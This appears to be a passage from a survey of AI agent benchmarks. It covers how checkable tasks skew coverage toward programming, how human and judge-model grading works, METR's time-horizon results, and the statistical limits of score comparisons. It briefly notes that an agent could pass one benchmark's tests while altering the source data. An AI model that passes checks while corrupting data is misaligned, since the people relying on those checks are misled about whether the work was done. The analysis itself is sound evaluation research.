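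The study measures preference rather than task success. Maintainers may close a working pull request because they don't want the feature or because somebody else has already fixed the problem. A person on Stack Overflow may accept the first answer that helps and never read a better one. The score of 0.550 for programs therefore does not estimate how often tests misjudge whether code works. The results do suggest that a benchmark based on tests alone would poorly predict which changes maintainers will merge, and that adding written criteria would improve its predictions.

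## Surveys of the work that checkable benchmarks cover and omit

Even if a verifier agreed with maintainers about every patch, its scores would cover only the work that benchmark builders had turned into tasks. To see how much work is left out, researchers have compared benchmark tasks with the jobs people do, and benchmarks with each other.

### Mapping benchmark tasks to jobs

The broadest comparison is by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and matched them to O\*NET, a US government database of the work done in 1,016 occupations. O\*NET groups occupations into 23 families, such as management or legal work, which the researchers call domains. It also lists activities that many jobs share, such as getting information, which they call skills.

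To save money, the survey drew small batches of tasks from the larger benchmarks until further batches added few new domains or skills. This left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 labeled each task with every domain and skill that applied, based on the task's instruction. Most tasks (77.1%) fell into more than one domain.

The researchers checked this mapping in two ways. On 90 randomly chosen tasks, the model and two people agreed on 90.9% of the domains and 89.3% of the skills. Three graduate students also graded the model's choices for a sample from each benchmark, and accepted about 92% of the domains and 93% of the skills. The students saw the model's answer before judging it, which probably made them more likely to agree. Most disagreements involved vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

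Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in the computing and mathematics domain, mostly in programming, though that domain accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other domains where people work mostly on computers have very few tasks.

| Domain | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
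| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The 7.6% figure somewhat overstates the mismatch, because total employment includes cooks, drivers and others whose work an agent can't do from a computer. The gaps in management and law are better evidence of a mismatch, since most of that work is digital. Legal work's 0.3% is only about 58 examples, so a few dozen mapping errors could halve or double it, but the share would still be tiny.

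The percentages also depend on the sampling. Three benchmarks supply 68% of the 72,342 tasks but only 14% of the sample. The results therefore show roughly where builders have put their effort, benchmark by benchmark. The shares among all the tasks could be quite different.

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. Few tasks involve interacting with other people, though most jobs require it.

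A domain can look better covered than it is, because the mapping uses a task's instruction and ignores what the verifier checks. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) describe a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, that asks for a script to upload a list of users to a storage service. They classify the task partly as record-keeping. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the list. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could change the source data and still pass.

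Naming an occupation can also overstate how much of its work a benchmark covers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) matches 114 of its benchmark's items to the work of economists, but these items cover only 2 of the 10 activities relevant to that job.

### Whether ease of checking explains the gaps

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders have favoured "methodological convenience", choosing domains where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. This is plausible, but the study measures the mismatch without testing its cause. A test would need to rate how easily a program could check typical work in each domain, then see whether those ratings predict the number of benchmark tasks after controlling for other influences.

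Several other factors probably contribute to programming's dominance in benchmarks. Programmers publish enormous amounts of code, along with the complaints that led to each change, while lawyers and managers usually have to keep their documents private. Benchmark builders tend to be computer scientists, who can judge a programming task themselves but would have to hire someone to judge a contract. Programming is also useful in many other fields, as Wang and colleagues point out, so builders may think it deserves the extra attention. Because programming has all these advantages and is also easy to check, we can't tell from its dominance which factor matters most.

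Architecture and engineering have only 0.7% of the examples, even though much engineering work ends in a number that a program could check, such as the load a beam can carry. Ease of checking is evidently not enough to attract benchmark builders. They also sometimes build benchmarks for work that has no verifier. *JobBench* (2026), for example, mentions a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning that uses grading criteria written by experts.

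A benchmark that relies on a verifier can still cover many subjects. GAIA, a set of questions with short answers that a program can check, touches 47.8% of the domains, as many as GDPval, whose tasks human experts grade. But answering a factual question about a legal subject is very different from doing a lawyer's work.

Evidence about the effect of filtering is more direct within programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes, 9% are new features and 4% reorganise existing code. Reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish about 91% of the tasks within an hour. Brand and Denain trace this to the selection rules. The original builders kept only changes that came with new or modified tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and OpenAI's reviewers then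 removed unclear issues.

The need for a verifier did shape the selection here, because without tests the verifier would have had nothing to run. But Brand and Denain don't compare the chosen changes with the rejected ones, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern comes from the filter and how much from the kinds of change programmers usually make.

### How 445 benchmarks chose their tasks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They examined whether the benchmarks measure what their builders say they do, a property called construct validity. One question was how the builders chose tasks from all those that could represent the ability being tested.

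In 12.3% of cases, builders used only readily available datasets (convenience sampling). The review's results section lists another 27.0% as doing so in part, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the overall figure, so the total is either 27% or about 39%. In 46.2% of cases, builders at least partly used criterion sampling, which means keeping whatever meets a stated rule, such as that a program can check the task. Builders drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range of possibilities in 17.1% of cases, and drew all of them that way in 7.0%.

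Random selection helps only if the pool of tasks represents the work of interest. OpenAI chose many of SWE-bench Verified's tasks at random, but only from those that had passed its review. The benchmark can therefore represent those tasks well and still be a poor sample of the issues programmers deal with.

Bean and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Even with a correct answer key, this choice of questions means that a model could get every answer right and still struggle with the same problems if the numbers were larger.

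Builders preferred answers that are easy to check before most agent benchmarks existed. In the review, 81.3% of benchmarks were scored at least partly by exact matching against a correct answer, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Only 13.0% used any human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures don't show that exact matching led builders to choose less realistic tasks, because builders could have chosen both to save time and money.

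The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, and it ends in 2024, before many of today's agent benchmarks appeared.

### Two benchmarks of command-line work

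Two sets of checkable tasks from the same field can also differ widely. TerminalWorld's tasks come from recordings of people at work, while experts write the tasks for Terminal-Bench. Chu and colleagues found that 91% of the 1,280 commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions do not appear in Terminal-Bench. Many of the missing commands manage cloud services or containers.

Some of this difference is due to size, since TerminalWorld has 1,530 tasks and Terminal-Bench had 241. A larger collection will nearly always include more rare commands. Different commands may also do much the same job, so the overlap in what agents have to know is probably greater than 9%.

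Chu and colleagues also compared the scores of eight models on the two benchmarks, using TerminalWorld's smaller set of 200 tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | TerminalWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.5% | 57.0% |
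| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.0% | 49.0% |

The correlation is r = 0.20, where 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that TerminalWorld tests distinct abilities. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.80, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or negative.

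Removing a single model can change the correlation substantially. It rises to about 0.57 without GPT-5.5 and falls to about −0.18 without MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.5's scores on the two benchmarks also come from quite different setups. On Terminal-Bench, it ran in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex CLI, at a very high reasoning setting, while on TerminalWorld it ran in Terminus-2 at a medium setting. The change of program probably doesn't fully explain the difference in its results, because GPT-5.5 scored only 48.5% when Chu and colleagues ran it on TerminalWorld in Codex CLI, but the difference in reasoning effort may matter.

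The models are also very similar in ability. Six of the eight Terminal-Bench scores lie within 6 points of each other. The TerminalWorld scores span only 13.5 points, and each has a margin of error of about 7 points. When real differences are this small, chance can easily hide a relationship between two tests. If Chu and colleagues had added an old model that scored 10% on both benchmarks, the correlation would have risen to about 0.93, even with the same tasks and the same scores for the other eight models.

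Comparing eight models can't establish why the rankings differ between the two benchmarks, but it is still useful to someone choosing among those models. GPT-5.5 leads Terminal-Bench by 13 points and comes sixth on TerminalWorld, so a lead on one benchmark need not carry over to the other, at least under the conditions in which people report the scores.

Chu and colleagues offer some evidence that knowledge of specialised tools affects whether agents succeed. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that appears in the reference solution. One agent that had to produce a DjVu document spent 56 steps building the file by hand, although the sandbox had programs that could create it. But successful agents often avoid the reference solution's commands too, so the 55.3% would be easier to interpret alongside the corresponding figure for successful attempts.

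Even a precise correlation would need interpretation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise a model for refusing harmless ones. Builders designed the over-refusal tests to catch what tests of harmful requests miss, so the strong negative correlation suggests that they work. In other cases, a low correlation may mean one of the tests is faulty.

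### Conversations that become specifications

Benchmark builders can also leave out part of the work in an episode they keep. In SessionFarmer, 87.6% of tasks draw on later messages, so the original agent usually learned some requirements as the work went on. The agent under test receives them all at the start.

Lu and colleagues had a model write task descriptions from different amounts of the conversation to see how much the later parts add. They compared each description with a separate list of everything the programmer had asked for. For 34 tasks that spanned several sessions, descriptions based on the opening message fully covered 26% of the requirements on average. Coverage rose to 54% with the first session and 75% with the complete record. For 20 single-session tasks, it rose from 49% with the opening message to 78% with the whole session.

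The task often changed in the later sessions. Lu and colleagues labelled what happened in them by purpose, and 36.8% of the labels were for adding new behaviour, 27.6% for changing or replacing an earlier requirement, and 18.4% for clarifying a condition. An agent that works from the final specification never has to undo what it has just built because the programmer changed a requirement.

Some requirements began as an agent's suggestion, which the programmer approved. The specification includes these too, so the agent under test only has to carry out an idea that the original agent had to come up with.

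The chess club's task has the same gap on a smaller scale. Ann is on both the spring and summer lists, and a careful assistant might ask whether the two entries are the same person. Because the instructions already say to write the names "without duplicates", an agent that would have asked gets the same score as one that would never have thought to.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines work openness as how much an agent has to find out for itself because nobody specified it beforehand. Work persistence is how far the agent's responsibility continues after it delivers a result, for instance because someone has to review the work or later events affect it. SessionFarmer's specifications reduce openness, and its tests reduce persistence by ending the task at delivery.

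Lu and colleagues made this choice because a fixed specification lets them give every agent the same task and repeat it. But a benchmark can include some conversation and still use a verifier. τ-bench has a simulated customer, and Lu and colleagues mention SWE-Together, which pairs reconstructed coding tasks with simulated users.

Checking only the final state also gives limited credit for asking clarifying questions. If the customer has two cards on file, an agent that guesses the right one passes that task just like an agent that asked which to use, though the agent that asks should do better over many tasks.

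### What narrow tests are still good for

Defenders of checkable benchmarks can reply that a test can be useful without covering the whole labour market. A team that wants an agent to fix small Python bugs needs a good test of that, and legal tasks would add nothing. Brand and Denain argue similarly that SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow slice of software engineering, but that very high scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. Engineers could then spend more time on design and new features.

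Later audits and maintainers' reviews make that evidence weaker than it seemed in 2025, because some tests are faulty and models have memorised some of the fixes. Even so, if a verifier's error rates stay the same and the gain doesn't come from memorised answers, a higher pass rate means that agents are completing more of the tasks.

Narrow tests also give more precise results for the work they cover. If all 200 tasks in a benchmark are cancellations, an agent's success rate on cancellations has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the benchmark instead has 10 tasks for each of 20 kinds of work, the overall average is about as precise, but the margin for each kind is around 30 points, so the benchmark could hardly show whether an agent had improved at any one of them.

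Scores on a narrow test may even indicate other abilities. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often correlated as strongly as their rankings on two tests of the same kind. But the models they tested ranged from very small to very large, which tends to raise correlations, just as adding a weak model would in the comparison of TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench. They also tested single answers, not the longer work that agents do.

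Results from the same study suggest that an agent's lead on tasks with an expected answer may shrink or disappear on work that somebody has to read and judge. Tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used a judge model to grade free responses mostly ranked models in similar orders. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge model predicted the similarity of their rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. For example, one multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests that a judge model graded.

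## Benchmarks that keep tasks no program can check

Builders can keep a task that no program can check by having people or a judge model grade it. The shop that wanted a kind apology could show an experienced employee the agent's letter and one by a colleague, without names, and ask which is better. It could also ask whether a sensible manager would send the agent's letter. Or it could have a judge model look up the order and check the letter's facts against it.

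Published benchmarks use all three methods. They include work that a verifier can't grade, such as slide decks and animations, but they also filter tasks in their own ways.

### Experts compare two unlabelled results

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose tasks by economic importance. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and picked 44 occupations that involve mainly computer work and have the highest total earnings in their sector. People in those occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the product the expert delivered. People reviewed every task at least three times. The main results cover 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

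Other experts in the same occupation grade a model by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at the occupation's median wage. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000, though later comparisons on the same task are probably quicker.

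Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that each expert finds it with probability x, independently of the other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

x² + (1 − x)² = 0.71,

which gives x ≈ 0.82. With graders like these, a model whose work is truly better 30% of the time would win about 37% of comparisons, because mistakes in both directions pull the result towards 50%. Experts probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is plainly worse. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, less than the 18% that mistakes alone would have given it. Some disagreements may not be mistakes at all, since two good accountants can want different things from a report.

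Experts could also sometimes guess who had made a deliverable. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Such clues could affect the judgment of a grader who disliked AI work.

In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of seven models, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. Appearance had a large effect on the ratings. GPT-5 was strong on accuracy but lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt that told it to check its layout, among other instructions, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

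Work that loses to the human's can still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they considered about 29% unfit for use, including 3% that would have been harmful or dangerous. They rated about half acceptable but weaker than the human's, and preferred GPT-5's version in the remaining 23%.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only 5 points less than they agreed with each other, but the researchers still recommend human graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, grades GDPval tasks with a judge model. In a consistency check, pairs of judge models agreed between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time. This higher agreement doesn't make judge models more reliable than experts, because models can agree by making the same mistake.

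### Would a reasonable client accept the work?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from complete projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do, such as an animation, an architectural design or a small game. They recruited 358 freelancers through the hiring website Upwork and bought 550 samples of past work for an average of $41 each. The finished benchmark has 240 projects, some from other sources. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

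The researchers first tried grading with detailed criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. Evaluators therefore judge the work as a whole. They read the brief, open the freelancer's deliverable and the agent's, and decide whether the agent's satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides.

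An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, and grading one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours, far less than GDPval requires. Evaluators can work quickly because one serious fault is enough to reject a deliverable. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. Some videos lasted a few seconds when the brief required several minutes. A program could have caught many of these faults, leaving the evaluators' time for the deliverables that needed judgement.

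The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but much of that agreement could be chance because nearly every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time.

The evaluators' reliability is easier to judge from a separate exercise, in which they compared two agents' deliverables and could prefer either one or call them equal. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, against about 33% expected by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptance to fall as agents produce better work. They also recheck every deliverable that evaluators accept, which guards against false acceptances but not false rejections.

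In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed 2.5% of the 240 projects and the weakest completed 0.8%, a difference of four projects. These agents are over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Unlike GDPval's experts, the evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's. In a METR study, maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, so even good professional work might fail a strict evaluator. Grading a second freelancer's work on the same briefs would show how much of the agents' failure rate comes from the standard.

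### A judge model that can inspect the result

A judge model is cheaper than an expert, but it may accept a false claim if it reads only the record of an agent's work. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores judge models rather than agents, and tests whether they judge better when they can use tools to inspect the result.

The researchers collected 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, mostly adapted from existing benchmarks. The tasks involve searching the web, managing files and databases, or editing documents in office programs. For all tasks except the searches, a program replays the agent's actions in a fresh sandbox to restore the final state, so the judge can open the files, query the database or look at the screen before giving a verdict. For searches, the judge can look up the evidence online.

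Shi and colleagues compare the verdicts with known labels and calculate

F1 = 2TA / (2TA + FA + FR),

where TA is the number of successful attempts that the judge accepts, FA the number of failed attempts that it accepts, and FR the number of successful ones that it rejects. The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100.

| Judge model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5 | not tested |
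| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

Tools raised the scores of both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 13 points. This put DeepSeek-V3.2, but not GPT-5-mini, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools. The gain varied widely by task. For GPT-5-mini, it was 31 points on slide presentations and under 2 on databases. Increasing the amount of reasoning helped less reliably than gathering more evidence. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 76.0 at a medium reasoning setting but fell back to 73.8 at a high one, while DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as the researchers let it take more steps.

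These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted every attempt would score 67 if half of the attempts had succeeded. Several leading models without tools scored below 67, and judges with tools scored only moderately above it.

The labels also limit what AJ-Bench can establish, because measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing the right verdict. For files, databases and office documents, verifier programs produced the labels and people then corrected the mistakes. Much of the benchmark therefore measures how well judges assess work that a program can mostly check. Their accuracy could be quite different when judging whether an apology is kind. In the search tasks, people labeled most of the attempts, but 27 were labeled by a majority vote of six models, which may share a judge's errors.

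Judges with tools also cost more than judges that only read. Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models in their main comparison because of their budget, and each attempt at an office task needs its own cloud computer for the replay.

### What these benchmarks leave out

Both human-graded benchmarks leave out work that involves other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between individuals. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, because it requires contact with the client, and project management, because it requires a team. Neither would include a task such as calming an angry customer over several messages. τ-bench, which a program grades, does have a simulated customer.

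Other exclusions depend on what the graders can open. GDPval omits tasks that need proprietary software. Mazeika and colleagues show deliverables to evaluators in a web browser, so they dropped formats that the browser couldn't display. They also excluded back-end development, which means programming the parts of a website that run on a server. Software tests can check a lot of back-end work, so using human graders excluded work that a filter for program-checkable tasks would have kept.

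The Remote Labor Index also excludes search-engine optimisation, because evaluators can't wait months to see whether a website rises in the rankings. Of Upwork's 64 categories of work, 43 met the researchers' criteria, and the finished projects cover 23.

GDPval uses human graders, but its tasks still lack the uncertainty that real work often begins with. The requests contain the full context, and the model can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed.

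AJ-Bench partly reverses the usual filter. Its builders removed search questions with short, easily verified answers because these would hardly test a judge. They rewrote some of the others to allow many correct answers, for instance by asking for any three or five examples of something. For office programs, however, they applied the usual filter, removing tasks with subjective elements and keeping only those whose completion shows up as a concrete change on the screen. A request to make a slide more attractive, for example, would have been removed.

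### METR's tasks with and without checkable answers

The best evidence about work that no program can check would come from running the same agents on that work and on tasks a program can check. METR did something close to this in November 2026, when it evaluated abilities relevant to AI research.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon of a public model was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

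METR also set tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

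The result on philosophical arguments is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. Models match skilled people at checkable coding tasks but are worse than them at judging arguments, which suggests that checkable scores overstate how well models do this kind of work. A model that is worse than people at assessing arguments will probably also be worse at grading essays, which is a reason for caution about using models as judges.

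The result on evaluation design is harder to interpret. A competent design may still be of no use to specialists who already have better ones, and designs written by people might often be of no use to them either. To compare the models with people, METR's researchers would have to score designs from both without knowing who wrote them.

METR sometimes limits its conclusions to work it can measure well. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based that finding mainly on one task, which involves speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

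Even on checkable tasks, METR's time horizons are uncertain because they depend on how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

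### Why the scores can't be subtracted

In the earlier formula for overall success, a is an agent's success rate on checkable tasks and b is its rate on the rest. Taking a from one benchmark and b from another is unreliable, because even two benchmarks graded by people can give very different values for the same model. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

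Several differences between the benchmarks contribute to this gap. GDPval's tasks take a professional about 7 hours on average, while the Remote Labor Index's projects take 29 and involve far more design, audio and video. GDPval's graders are experts from the occupation who don't know whose work they are grading, while the Remote Labor Index's are trained evaluators who know which deliverable is the professional's. Neither percentage is GPT-5's general success rate on work that no program can check.

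The pass mark can change the answer even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose a program can check 30% of the shop's tasks and the agent succeeds at 80% of those. The rest are apologies. A manager would send 90% of the agent's letters, but only 40% are as good as those of the shop's best writer. Overall success is then

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87

by the first standard and 0.52 by the second. The agent is either better or worse at apologies than at cancellations, depending on what the shop counts as success.

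*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from internal use with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job that an agent can take over at work.

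But internal tasks differ from benchmark tasks in more than whether a program can check them. They may also involve unfamiliar code, unclear requests or slow computer systems. In the OpenAI data that Naam uses, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Code is usually easier to test than monitoring, so agents' success evidently depends on more than how easily their work can be checked.

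A fair comparison would start with a random sample from a benchmark's original pool, including tasks the builders later dropped. The same agents would attempt every task, and the same people would grade all the results by one standard, with some human-produced results mixed in. For the tasks the builders kept, researchers could also compare the people's grades with the program's. In METR's work on coding agents, people and tests graded the same patches, but only for issues that came with tests.

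### Noisy verdicts or none

Builders who prefer programs can point to problems with the alternatives. A developer testing a new version of its agent every day can't spend $170,000 each time. Expert verdicts are also hard to reproduce, since a second laboratory would have to hire different people, who might prefer a different style. A judge model solves the cost problem, but it may favour certain writing styles, and its mistakes are hard to measure on the work where builders need it most.

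Even so, an unreliable grader can be much better than no grader. Without any evidence on its unscored tasks, the shop could say only that its agent's overall success was between 24% and 94%. Suppose reviewers grade 50 randomly chosen attempts at those tasks and accept 30, but each verdict has only an 82% chance of being right, the figure implied by GDPval's agreement rate. The correction for an imperfect verifier gives

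b = (0.60 − 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 0.66,

with a margin of error of about 0.21 instead of the 0.14 that perfect reviewers would give. Overall success is then between roughly 55% and 85%. The range is less than half as wide as before, and grading more attempts would narrow it further.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers make random mistakes at a known rate. If they all mark an agent down because its letters sound machine-written, more reviews will make the shop more confident in a wrong number. The shop could test for this bias by mixing in letters from its own staff, some of them also rewritten in the agent's style, and checking whether reviewers judge the two versions of the same apology differently.
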